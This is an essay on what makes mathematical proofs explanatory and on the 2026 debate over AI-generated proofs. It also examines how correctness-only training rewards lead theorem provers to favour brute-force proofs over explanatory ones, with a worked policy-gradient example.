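Equally expert readers can want different things from a proof. Karl Weierstrass, who distrusted geometric intuition, used a formula to define an unbroken curve that has no tangent at any point. In 1904 Helge von Koch, who could follow the proof, accepted that the example worked but complained that the formula hid the geometry, so one could not see why the curve had no tangent. He constructed a curve of his own by replacing the middle third of a line segment with a triangular bump, then repeating this on every resulting segment without end.

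Delarivière and colleagues also give the reader part of the explanatory work that Steiner assigned to the √2 proof. The reader notices the characterizing property, chooses a family of similar objects and sees how the theorem changes across the family. The reader's aims determine the family, which Steiner left undefined. Someone who wants to know which whole numbers have irrational square roots will learn a lot from the factorisation proof. Someone who thinks of √2 as the diagonal of a square, and wants to see in the figure why no unit of length fits both the side and the diagonal a whole number of times, will need a different proof.

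### Schemas and working memory

In *Functional explanation in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2019) adopt the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's idea that an explanation is whatever produces understanding in the right way. They hold that people understand a subject better the more they know about it and the better connected that knowledge is. They think this knowledge takes the form of schemas, which are structures in long-term memory that let someone treat many pieces of information as one. Chess grandmasters, for example, have schemas for many arrangements of the pieces and recognise them at once.

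People need schemas because working memory, where conscious thought takes place, is small. It holds about seven items, perhaps fewer, and loses them within 30 seconds unless the person rehearses them. The telephone number 01123 581321 is hard to keep in mind while doing something else, but easy for anyone who notices that its digits are the start of the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21), in which each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it.

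Inglis and Mejía-Ramos conclude that a proof is more likely to explain if it draws attention to its main ideas and makes them easy to connect with schemas the reader already has. Dividing the material between words and pictures also helps, because working memory handles the two separately. On this view, Steiner, Kitcher and Lange each found a feature that makes understanding more likely and mistook it for a definition of explanation.

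Steiner's characterizing property, for instance, works as a memory cue. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (2021), Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues apply this to the proof that √2 is irrational. Because the proof relies on prime factorisation, it helps readers link what they know about factorisation with what they know about irrational numbers. The cue doesn't work for readers who know nothing about factorisation.

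Inglis and Mejía-Ramos also expect most proofs by contradiction to explain poorly. In a common proof that there are infinitely many primes, the reader has to reason about the largest prime, which doesn't exist, and nobody can form a coherent schema for it. By the same reasoning, Wilhelm's direct version of the √2 proof should be easier to learn from than the version that starts by assuming √2 is a fraction.

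Another of their examples is that the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999 contain the digit 7 exactly 50,000 times. One can prove this by counting the 7s in each block of ten, then each hundred, and so on, but most readers already know everything this proof uses. One can also add 0 to the list and write every number with five digits, so that 306 becomes 00306. The list then contains every string of five digits once, so all ten digits occur equally often among its 500,000 digits. Readers of this second proof learn to treat numbers as strings of symbols and can connect arithmetic with methods for counting combinations.

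D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics* (2024), agree that an explanation is whatever produces the right kind of understanding, but argue that good schemas are neither necessary nor sufficient for that understanding. The algebraic proof about calculator numbers explains why 37 divides them all, but teaches readers almost nothing about those numbers except that their digits are evenly spaced.

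Their example in the other direction is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check a very large number of cases. The proof draws on a century of well-organised knowledge, but in 2016 the mathematician Paul Seymour still wanted to know the "real" reason the theorem is true.

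The calculator example seems the stronger objection. In the other case, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos could reply that the proof uses specialists' schemas without improving them. D'Alessandro and Lehet admit it is hard to tell whether the proof improves them, but they deny that a proof can explain only if it teaches its readers something new.

Their own proposal is that a proof explains if it meets the objective of the person looking for an explanation. That person may want to link different subjects, understand a result intuitively, find out what it depends on, or see why something surprising was to be expected. The computer proof of the four-colour theorem meets none of these objectives.

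### An expert, a student and another AI

Number theorists enjoy the proof with Gaussian integers, but it would baffle a student who had never met complex numbers. On a proof-based account, the student's confusion is irrelevant. On the contextual account, the proof explains the theorem to the number theorists but not yet to the student, who can still learn about complex numbers. Delarivière and colleagues claim that even the most explanatory proof explains nothing to readers who haven't yet done the work it requires. They do not claim that the easiest proof is the most explanatory.

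Experts who already know everything in a proof are a harder case for Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, because these readers have no understanding left to gain. Yet experts often call elementary proofs explanatory. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest that the experts have less knowledgeable readers in mind, as teachers do when they choose a proof for a class. D'Alessandro and Lehet object that a proof would then stop explaining anything to its readers once they had mastered it, which doesn't match their own experience.

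Suppose an AI prover writes a proof that no human can follow, but a second AI can fill in a deleted step, adapt the proof to related theorems and use it to prove new ones. Avigad intends his account to apply to neural networks as well as to students and whole communities, so on his account the second AI understands the proof. Delarivière and colleagues explicitly count a sophisticated automated theorem prover as a possible reader, so on their account the proof could explain the theorem to the second AI but not to any human.

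The definition that Inglis and Mejía-Ramos use doesn't rule out an AI reader either, but their predictions about which proofs explain come from research on human memory. A language model can have many thousands of words available at once, and it may gain nothing from a proof that divides its material between words and pictures. Some features of a proof probably help both human and AI readers, though. Avigad points out that automated provers also work with a small set of active facts and fetch others from a larger store as they need them, so splitting a long proof into short, self-contained lemmas could help both. The extent of this overlap would matter a great deal to anyone who used an AI reader in place of a human one.

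### Arguments that only feel illuminating

Someone who has just learned the proof with Gaussian integers might reason as follows. A sum of two squares is the square of a distance in the plane, and the proof works because multiplying Gaussian integers multiplies their distances from zero. A sum of three squares is the square of a distance in space. So the product of two sums of three squares should also be a sum of three squares.

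The conclusion is false, even though following the argument can feel like seeing the deeper reason for the theorem. The numbers 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are each the sum of three squares of whole numbers, but their product, 15, is not. The argument assumes that points in space can be multiplied the way points in the plane can, and no such multiplication exists.

On an ability account, a reader who believes this argument has gained only a feeling of understanding. They are now less accurate, because they would give the wrong answer if asked about 15. Delarivière and colleagues report almost unanimous agreement among philosophers that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

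Inglis and Mejía-Ramos define explaining without mentioning truth, so whether a false argument can explain depends on the theory of understanding combined with their definition. The theory they favour treats understanding as a kind of knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so the argument about three squares would not count as an explanation. A good understanding of a subject can still include a few minor false beliefs. If understanding were only a matter of well-connected beliefs, the false argument would be much harder to exclude.

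They also think that people judge whether a proof explains a theorem by comparing how well they seem to understand the theorem before and after reading the proof. People sometimes misjudge their own understanding, so a reader could sincerely rate the three-squares argument as highly explanatory. Lean would reject any attempt to formalise that argument. But Lean can't check the prose accompanying a correct formal proof for a misleading analogy, and a reader might remember the analogy better than the proof.

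### Whether explanation becomes subjective

A proof can explain a theorem to one reader and not to another without explanation being a matter of opinion. A teacher can find out whether a particular student can extend the √2 argument to √12, and the student may be mistaken about it. D'Alessandro and Lehet likewise hold that a proof either meets a given objective or doesn't, whatever its readers believe.

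A more serious worry is that readers might differ so much that nobody could say anything general about which proofs explain. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos reply that people differ in what they have learned, and to some extent in working memory capacity, but that everyone's working memory is small and has the same basic structure. D'Alessandro and Lehet similarly write that "most of us are built on the same cognitive template". Delarivière and colleagues add that mathematicians with similar training share much of their knowledge and many of their aims, and suggest that it may be better to speak of communities than of individual readers. So we should expect considerable agreement about which proofs explain, with some lasting disagreement. Researchers can test this by asking mathematicians to compare proofs.

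The limits human readers share are more useful for ruling proofs out than for ranking the ones that remain. They make it nearly certain that no one will learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true by reading 17 million lines of Lean. They don't settle whether Weierstrass or von Koch gave the better explanation, because human readers can follow both and the disagreement was about aims. Anyone training a prover to explain would therefore have to decide who its readers are and what they should be able to do after reading a proof.

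### Explanation outside proofs

If an explanation is whatever produces understanding, there is no obvious reason it must be a proof. D'Alessandro's *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* collects passages in which mathematicians credit a theorem, a theory or a diagram with explaining something, and no proof plays any obvious part. In one, the writer asks why 12 is not a sum of two squares. The writer answers with a theorem, stated without proof, that a whole number is a sum of two squares exactly when every prime that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 occurs an even number of times in its factorisation. The prime 3 occurs once in 12, so 12 is not a sum of two squares.

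Even an unproved statement can seem to offer an explanation. The Hadwiger conjecture, from 1943, includes the four-colour theorem as a special case. When Seymour discussed it in 2016, it was still open and nobody had much idea what a proof would look like. D'Alessandro takes Seymour to suggest that the conjecture, if true, would give the real reason for the four-colour theorem. Lange accepts that a theorem can explain its special cases, but only if it has a proof that treats all the cases alike. D'Alessandro replies that mathematicians can see what the conjecture would explain without knowing whether it has such a proof.

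Diagrams, definitions and analogies can help too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the sum 1 + 2 + … + n as a staircase of squares, and two copies of the staircase form a rectangle. The picture makes the same point as the pairing proof, and the encyclopedia rates it well above induction at showing why the formula has its form. One could call this picture a proof, but D'Alessandro doubts that all explanatory diagrams are proofs.

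The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ellen Lehet's argument that some definitions may explain, and Lange's work on proofs that explain by analogy. Avigad gives the example of Bernhard Riemann, who advanced understanding in number theory with a definition that extended the zeta function to complex numbers. Number theorists credit this step, and the use of complex analysis, with enabling Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem decades later, in 1896.

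AI provers usually earn rewards for proving statements they are given. Adding a score for how well a proof explains would not change this. A prover would get no credit for a helpful picture, or for a conjecture that showed why several known theorems belong together. It would get credit for a new definition only if the definition led to a better proof of the given statement.

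## Whether understanding is the purpose of proof

A correct proof that nobody can follow is enough if the purpose of a proof is to establish that a theorem is true, but it is unfinished at best if the purpose is to help people understand mathematics. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly with human proofs in mind. In 2026 mathematicians took up the argument in public because AI companies were announcing solutions to famous problems faster than anyone could study them.

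### The standard view

According to what philosophers call the standard view, a prose proof is good because a corresponding formal proof exists. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) reject this view in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, but they quote careful versions of it by Yacin Hamami and Jeremy Avigad. Hamami holds that a proof is rigorous if and only if someone can routinely translate it into a formal proof, and that only a rigorous proof justifies its theorem. Avigad holds that a statement in ordinary mathematical prose is a theorem exactly when its translation into a formal language has a formal proof. On this view, a mathematician who judges a prose proof correct is in effect judging that a formal one exists, even if she has never thought about formal proofs.

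Avigad accepts that formalizing a proof may require filling gaps and correcting errors. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 work-years, fits his account better than Hamami's.

Jody Azzouni, another defender of the standard view, uses it to explain why mathematicians agree so well about which proofs are correct. On his account, they agree because the proofs they accept are the ones that successfully indicate a formal proof. The view also makes AI provers look very attractive. If ordinary proofs are good because of the formal proofs they indicate, a machine that directly writes formal proofs is producing what matters. Weatherall and Wolfson report that people who build such systems often justify their work this way.

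But the standard view is mainly about what justifies believing a theorem, and someone can accept it and still want proofs to serve other purposes. Avigad and Hamami have both written about mathematical understanding, and Avigad thinks the qualities people look for in a readable proof may also help them tell whether a formal proof exists. So the disagreement is greatest with someone who thinks justification is a proof's only purpose.

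### Thurston's printout and Rav's oracle

The best-known statement of the opposite view is a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry and topology. Thurston thought that mathematicians find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics, and that theorems matter because they help with this. In his view, the argument over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand the proof, and few of them doubted the theorem or the computation. He also described people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise they have no use for the list.

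Thurston's examples show that mathematicians want more than answers, but they don't show that answers are worthless. He described the desire for understanding as "in addition to knowledge that the theorem is true". He also argued that giving credit mainly for theorems slows mathematics down, because it hides how much people who prove theorems depend on what others have taught them.

In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could settle the truth of any mathematical statement. He thought it would be a disaster, though someone who thinks mathematics is about establishing truths should be delighted by it. He argued that mathematicians invent most of their methods and concepts, and discover most links between theories, while looking for proofs. If they could get the answer by asking, they would lose the main reason to look.

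An oracle that answers only yes or no could be used to find formal proofs, just as an AI prover can. One would ask whether the theorem has a Lean proof of at most a million characters that begins with "a", then try "b", and so on until the oracle says yes, and then do the same for the second character. Each question is a mathematical statement, so the oracle can answer it. The answers would spell out a proof, if one that short exists, but the person asking might have no idea why it works. Rav's worry therefore also applies to a perfect AI prover.

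Rav may have been too pessimistic about what mathematicians would do next. The oracle answers only the questions people put to it, so they would still have to choose definitions and decide what is worth asking. They could also test a conjecture in seconds and use the time saved to find out why it holds. Weatherall and Wolfson report two further arguments from Rav. The first is that formalising a proof breaks its connection with its subject, such as groups or surfaces, and leaves only rules for manipulating symbols. The second is that new ideas rarely arise in a fully formal setting, and that automated provers cannot have ideas at all. The claim about provers now looks wrong. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, finds "some tremendous ideas" in the AI-generated papers that OpenAI released in October 2026.

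### Whether correctness is enough

Weatherall, a philosopher of science, and Wolfson, a mathematician, call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal proof system. They say it has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles that proofs play, and should play, in the pursuit of mathematical knowledge. They argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for epistemic value.

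They argue that correctness is not sufficient, because a correct proof may establish something that interests nobody. Lean will accept a proof that 7,853 × 6,421 = 50,424,113, and a prover could produce millions of similar theorems from which mathematicians would learn nothing relevant to their work. A theorem can also be uninteresting because it concerns structures unconnected to the rest of mathematics.

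They add that even a proof of an interesting theorem must contribute to mathematicians' understanding. It usually does so by showing how the theorem follows from results they already understand. By this standard, a proof that no human can understand has no epistemic value.

The point about interest seems right, but it affects few of the AI proofs that people argue about, because the companies choose problems that are already famous among mathematicians. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the requirement of understanding. Weatherall and Wolfson mostly present this requirement as common ground, quoting Thurston and the geometer Yuri Manin, rather than arguing for it. It also fits awkwardly with their definition of epistemic value, because one of the roles that proofs play is to entitle other mathematicians to use a theorem, and an unreadable proof can do that. They also acknowledge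 that just knowing a theorem is true can help people prove others. So they have a good case that correctness is only part of a proof's value, but a weaker case that a proof nobody understands has none.

### Whether correctness is necessary

Weatherall and Wolfson offer three arguments that correctness is unnecessary. They do not use the obvious one, an example of a proof that mathematicians accept but nobody can formalise, because they think no such example is possible. If mathematicians came to accept an argument that fitted no existing formal system, logicians would start designing a new system for it.

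They begin by arguing that no single formal system can set the standard for all of mathematics. For example, Gerhard Gentzen proved that the usual axioms for whole-number arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel had shown that those axioms cannot prove this about themselves unless they are contradictory, so Gentzen had to use a stronger principle. His proof is plainly valuable, although nobody can carry it out in the system it is about. This is a good argument against restricting mathematics to one system forever, but neither Hamami's definition nor Avigad's, as quoted, names a particular system.

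They also observe that mathematicians publish and accept results without formalising them, and almost never settle a dispute over an argument by formalising it. That was true for most of the history of mathematics, but it poorly describes how mathematicians now deal with long AI-generated proofs, which several proof checkers may have checked long before any expert understands the argument.

Their most interesting argument is about mistakes. In 1895 Henri Poincaré published *Analysis Situs*, the paper that launched algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. The paper was full of errors, and he wrote five supplements to deal with them. He wrongly claimed that a certain way of counting holes is enough to identify the three-dimensional sphere. He then discovered another space with the same counts, which led him to ask whether a stricter test would work, a question that became known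 as the Poincaré conjecture. Work on it and closely related problems led to three Fields Medals, and to a fourth that Grigori Perelman declined.

Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic is a similar case. Shortly before the final volume of his work appeared, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his assumptions led to a contradiction. The system's failure drew leading mathematicians into the study of foundations, and Weatherall and Wolfson call it one of the most productive mistakes in history.

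A defender of the standard view can agree with all of this, because neither Poincaré's false claim nor Frege's system was a proof of anything. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that incorrect proofs do not justify a theorem by themselves, and that mathematicians ultimately need correct ones. They reply that the value lies in the whole process of searching, criticising and repairing, and that the finished text is only its product. This is a reasonable view of what mathematicians gain from their work, and it shows that failed proofs can be very valuable, but it leaves open whether a successful proof could be valuable without being correct.

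These arguments stem from a disagreement about whether formal proofs make ordinary proofs good or merely reflect that they are. Weatherall and Wolfson regard logic as a mathematical model of how mathematicians reason, and compare it to the equations an engineer uses to design a bridge. The equations can reveal a weak point, but they aren't the reason the bridge stands. In their view, good arguments have formal counterparts because logicians designed their systems to fit arguments mathematicians already found convincing.

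This is plausible for a proof that someone first wrote in prose. When an AI prover works directly in Lean, there may be no earlier prose argument, and people believe the theorem because the kernel accepted the proof. Weatherall and Wolfson could answer that people trust the kernel's rules only because the rules match reasoning they already accepted. But this supports the rules in general, and the formal proof is still the only justification anyone has for the particular theorem.

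### The declarations of 2026

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) appeared in June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It says that mathematicians regard proofs as giving both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. It warns that automation could permanently destroy broader understanding of the field. It suggests, among other things, that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in any result that an automated tool obtains.

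Certainty and understanding appear side by side in that document. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had long encouraged mathematicians to try AI tools, explained that summer in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) why mathematicians might get one without the other. He argues that solving problems used to go along with developing theories, training students and understanding the world, so mathematicians could use solved problems as a proxy for everything else they wanted. He expects AI to break this connection, and cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

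Tao then breaks down what mathematicians want from a solution into five stages. Someone has to find a proof, verify it and communicate it clearly. Other mathematicians have to digest and accept it, and eventually it should become part of the standard theory that students learn. A Lean proof that nobody understands has completed only the first two stages. Tao recommends treating a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even after formal verification.

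On September 11, 2026, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists including himself. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that three days earlier OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The medallists call problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. They write that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that other mathematicians would spend years simplifying it until students could learn it. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. Within five days, more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration.

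Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) he agrees that people learn a great deal from working on problems, even ones they fail to solve. When he was about 11 he tried to prove the simplest case of Fermat's Last Theorem, that two positive cubes never add up to a cube. He started with the differences between successive cubes:

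1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

Each row lists the differences between neighbours in the row above. Gowers noticed that nth powers always eventually lead to a row that repeats n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Here n is 3, and 3! is 6. This did not prove the theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he met it again in class.

Gowers disagrees with the medallists about the primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value conceptual understanding because it helps them do so, while others mainly want understanding and value problems because they lead to it. He thinks mathematicians fall all along the spectrum between the two, and that this has been good for the subject. He counts himself among the problem solvers and does not want to tell them that their temperament is wrong.

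The difference mattered little in practice when nobody could solve a hard problem without understanding it. Now that AI provers can supply solutions, a person who wants understanding only as a means to solutions has less reason to call an unexplanatory proof a failure. But an AI-generated proof does nothing for a mathematician who wanted to solve the problem personally, rather than just see it solved, and it may take away the chance to do so.

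Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, raises a stronger challenge in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, and later accepted computer-assisted proofs. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and they regularly use theorems whose proofs they have not digested. To Nguyen, building on verified AI-generated proofs continues this practice, and understanding is in some sense a luxury. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and which anyone can now do with a satellite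 receiver.

Nguyen is right that no mathematician understands everything they use. But when someone cites a human's theorem without understanding its proof, at least one author has normally understood each part of that proof and could answer questions about it. With an AI-generated proof, there may be no such person. The comparison with longitude also assumes the point in dispute. Sailors wanted to know where they were, and a receiver gives them their position. If mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, learning that it is true gives them only part of what they want.

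### Theorems as a currency

In the second response published by Proofs and Prompts, the researcher M. Levent Doğan argues that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for output, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing a lot of it. David Bessis, a former research mathematician, had analysed those rewards in April in *The fall of the theorem economy*, which describes theorems as a currency. In his account, the profession's unwritten rules give no credit for a new definition, count exposition against its author, and reserve the best jobs for whoever proved the hardest theorems.

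Bessis thinks these rules worked because they were hard to cheat. Few people can judge objectively how good a definition is, but everyone can see that a famous conjecture has been proved, and proving one nearly always required new concepts. For example, Bessis became known for proving the classical K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, but he thinks the better mathematics was in two definitions from an earlier preprint that he never submitted to a journal. One of those definitions was a key ingredient in the proof.

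AI provers undermine this arrangement because they can prove a theorem without producing a concept that others can use. Bessis argues that a correct but unintelligible proof does not add to the shared body of mathematics. His main example is the company Math Inc's formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Members of the Mathlib community had been working on the same formalisation for years. Math Inc drew on their work, went silent, and then announced a finished proof of 200,000 lines. It lacked the general, reusable definitions and lemmas that would let Mathlib absorb it. Someone could still write those, but Math Inc already had the credit for finishing the formalisation first.

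The same thing can happen without AI. Bessis once announced a theorem on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write out the proof. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's reason to do so. This suggests that the damage comes largely from how mathematicians assign credit, which they could change. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", comparable to the traditional credit for solving open problems. Tao likewise wants less prestige for being first to a proof and more for exposition and refereeing.

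For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions and required a video with each one. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a 20- to 30-minute talk by an author who is visible on screen. The talk should cover the key ideas, the intuition behind the proofs and the main difficulties, and should give evidence that the authors understand their work. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

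The rule tests people directly and their proofs only indirectly. An author who has worked hard to understand an ugly proof may be able to explain it well. Viewers also can't question the speaker in a recording, and authors may use AI to organise the talk, so a fluent speaker could perhaps pass without understanding much. Still, the rule makes it more likely that each accepted paper has at least one human author who can explain it, which is close to the standard Tao proposes.

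### No value, less value, or harm

People who criticise unexplained AI proofs may mean that such proofs have no value, that they have less value than explanatory ones, or that producing them in bulk harms the search for insight. These claims need different evidence, and one can accept some of them without the others.

Weatherall and Wolfson come closest to saying that AI-generated proofs have no value. They write that even a perfectly sound one would be "of no value at all" except insofar as it stimulates human mathematicians to engage with it as they do with one another's work. This exception is large, since a textbook is also useless if nobody reads it. It also means that an AI-generated proof could become valuable when someone studies it. Calegari calls the OpenAI papers "atrociously written", so readers may have to work out the ideas before anyone can use them.

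Some proofs would be valuable even if nobody understood them. Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) asks whether readers would be satisfied with a Lean proof of P ≠ NP that they could not understand. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Many readers would be disappointed, but they would know the answer to one of the biggest questions in their field and could stop looking for fast methods that don't exist. Bessis, despite his criticism, thinks that unintelligible formal proofs may have significant value. He would spend billions on solving the equations that govern the plasma in a fusion reactor, even if people had to wait a century to understand the solution, but he wouldn't spend that much on the Riemann hypothesis.

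The claim that unexplained proofs have less value than explanatory ones is much easier to defend. It requires only that understanding is one of the things mathematicians want from a proof, which even Nguyen accepts. How much value is lost without an explanation depends on the theorem. An engineer who needs to know whether an equation has a solution may lose almost nothing. But if a conjecture mattered mainly because people expected its proof to teach them something, an unexplained proof may lack most of the value they hoped for. Calegari makes a related point about the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. He writes that solving every problem in it would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry.

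So far, the evidence on whether bulk production does harm is mostly about workload and incentives. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its public list for 2027 contains 1,665. Journal editors are getting more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American. Experts who spend time on these papers have less time to digest other results, and the Math Inc case shows how a finished proof can discourage people from writing a better one. None of this yet shows that mathematicians understand less than they otherwise would have. The medallists say digestion can take decades, so a few months of data couldn't settle the question.

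Provers that wrote proofs that explained more would supply much of the value missing from individual results and save experts some of the work of interpreting those results. They would do less about the loss of problems to work on. The medallists point out that supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills, and Gowers learned about difference sequences from a problem he never solved. A clear explanation of why two cubes never add up to a cube might have taught him something else, but he would have had less reason to write out the rows of differences.

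## Whether a correctness reward favours proofs that do not explain

People who build AI provers often blame their unreadable proofs on the reward. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, write that provers whose only reward is for correctness learn to produce proofs that are correct but convoluted. Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, a talk that criticises published AI-generated Lean proofs, likewise points out that the developers gave no reward for short or good ones. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

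1. The reward depends only on whether the proof is accepted.
2. Most theorems have many acceptable proofs, and few of them explain.
3. Training therefore selects among accepted proofs by how easily the model finds them.
4. How easily a model finds a proof does not depend on how well the proof explains.

If all of this is true, a prover will write explanatory proofs only when they happen to be easy to find. That is a weaker conclusion than saying it will avoid them.

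### What developers reward

The claim that only acceptance counts is exactly true of some provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, for example, writes a whole Lean proof in one go. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) describes training an early version of it with a reward for correctness alone.

Other provers work one tactic at a time, running each tactic in Lean and searching among the possible continuations. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which performed at the level of a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open prover whose search mostly follows AlphaProof's. A tactic can split a goal into several smaller ones, so a finished proof forms a tree, and the reward is minus the depth of the tree. NanoProof also removes redundant tactics from a proof before learning from it. In one typical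 run, it could simplify 59% of proofs longer than one tactic.

This reward measures acceptance, but it also favours short proofs and proofs that divide a problem into parts, which may help readers. For the theorem about calculator numbers, though, a single use of `decide` gets the best possible score, and the algebraic proof that explains the result probably scores lower.

Lean can also report on individual tactics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns these reports into rewards. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a failed proof, a tactic scores −0.05 if it comes before the first error, and −0.1 otherwise. With 64 attempts per problem, this training raised one prover's success rate on a set of competition problems from 56.7% to 59.2%, about twice the gain from rewarding whole proofs alone.

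Tactic-level rewards give a prover more information about where an attempt went wrong, but they still measure only correctness. In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1, whether it contains the main idea or proves an inequality that no later step uses. Kim and Yun's time limit on Lean's check probably affected style more. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30 seconds, and Kim and Yun attribute this to a bias towards shorter proofs.

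Many leading systems of 2025 and 2026 work differently. Ju and Dong describe Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, tools for running Lean and searching for theorems. The system solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam competition. By September 2026, several provers had solved all 672 Lean problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, according to a leaderboard cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI publish few details of how they train the general-purpose models behind the largest results of 2026, so it is hard to say how far the argument applies to those models.

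Other systems write their proofs in prose, which Lean can't check. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad this way. Training such a system on its proofs requires another way to grade them. DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, was trained using a second model that graded its proofs 0, ½ or 1, with full marks for a complete proof that clearly justified every step. This grader can penalise gaps and vague reasoning, so it should discourage some proofs that readers can't follow. But a clear check of all 16 calculator numbers would also deserve full marks, even though it doesn't explain the result.

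The first premise is therefore only roughly true. Developers do reward brevity, speed and completeness, on purpose or by accident, but none of these is the same as explaining.

### How many accepted proofs explain

Every theorem with a Lean proof has infinitely many, because anyone can add irrelevant steps. Macbeth found such steps in several AI-generated proofs. But we learn little about the choice a prover faces from comparing padded copies of one argument. Macbeth adds that even after trimming, there are still many ways to prove a statement, some easier to understand than others.

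Whether only a few of a theorem's correct proofs explain it depends on the theorem and on the theory of explanation. The proof that a group has only one neutral element is so short that almost any sensible version will use the same idea. On Lange's account, some theorems have no explanatory proof at all, so failing to find one is not a flaw in a prover. Nobody has counted the explanatory proofs for a large sample of theorems.

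The argument requires only that a prover starts out more likely to write an unexplanatory proof than an explanatory one, so it does not depend on the count. That assumption is plausible wherever a powerful tactic or a long calculation is enough to prove the theorem.

### Which accepted proof training favours

In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it produces its possible outputs. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that all policies that produce only correct outputs have the same expected correctness reward. A prover that always gives the same correct proof has an expected reward of 1, and so does one that chooses evenly among a hundred correct proofs. So if training ends up favouring one proof, the cause must be the way training changes the policy.

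A toy prover shows how a correctness reward can favour proofs that do not explain. It gives an explanatory proof with probability 0.1, a brute-force proof with probability 0.5, and a failed attempt with probability 0.4. Either proof earns a reward of 1, and a failure earns 0. The prover is a softmax policy, which means that each output has an adjustable number called a logit, and the output's probability is proportional to e raised to that number.

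The standard method, policy gradient, changes the logits in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. For an output with probability p and reward r, a step of size 1 changes the logit by

p × (r − average reward).

The average reward is 0.6, so the explanatory proof's logit changes by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, the brute-force proof's by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the failure's by 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24. Both proofs score 0.4 above the average, but the brute-force proof's logit increases five times as much because that proof was five times as likely. The ratio of the brute-force proof's probability to the explanatory proof's rises from 5:1 to about 5.9:1.

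| Update | Explanatory proof | Brute-force proof | Failure | Brute-force lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 5:1 |
| Policy-gradient step | 0.101 | 0.593 | 0.306 | 5.9:1 |
| Natural-gradient step | 0.134 | 0.669 | 0.197 | 5:1 |
| Step on one copy of each proof | 0.247 | 0.554 | 0.199 | 2.2:1 |

After one policy-gradient step, both proofs are more likely than before. After five, the probability of the explanatory proof has fallen to about 0.083, below where it started, and the other proof is about 9.6 times as likely. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes successful learning, which moves probability from failures to accepted proofs, from collapse, which occurs only when training concentrates the probability of success on far fewer kinds of solution.

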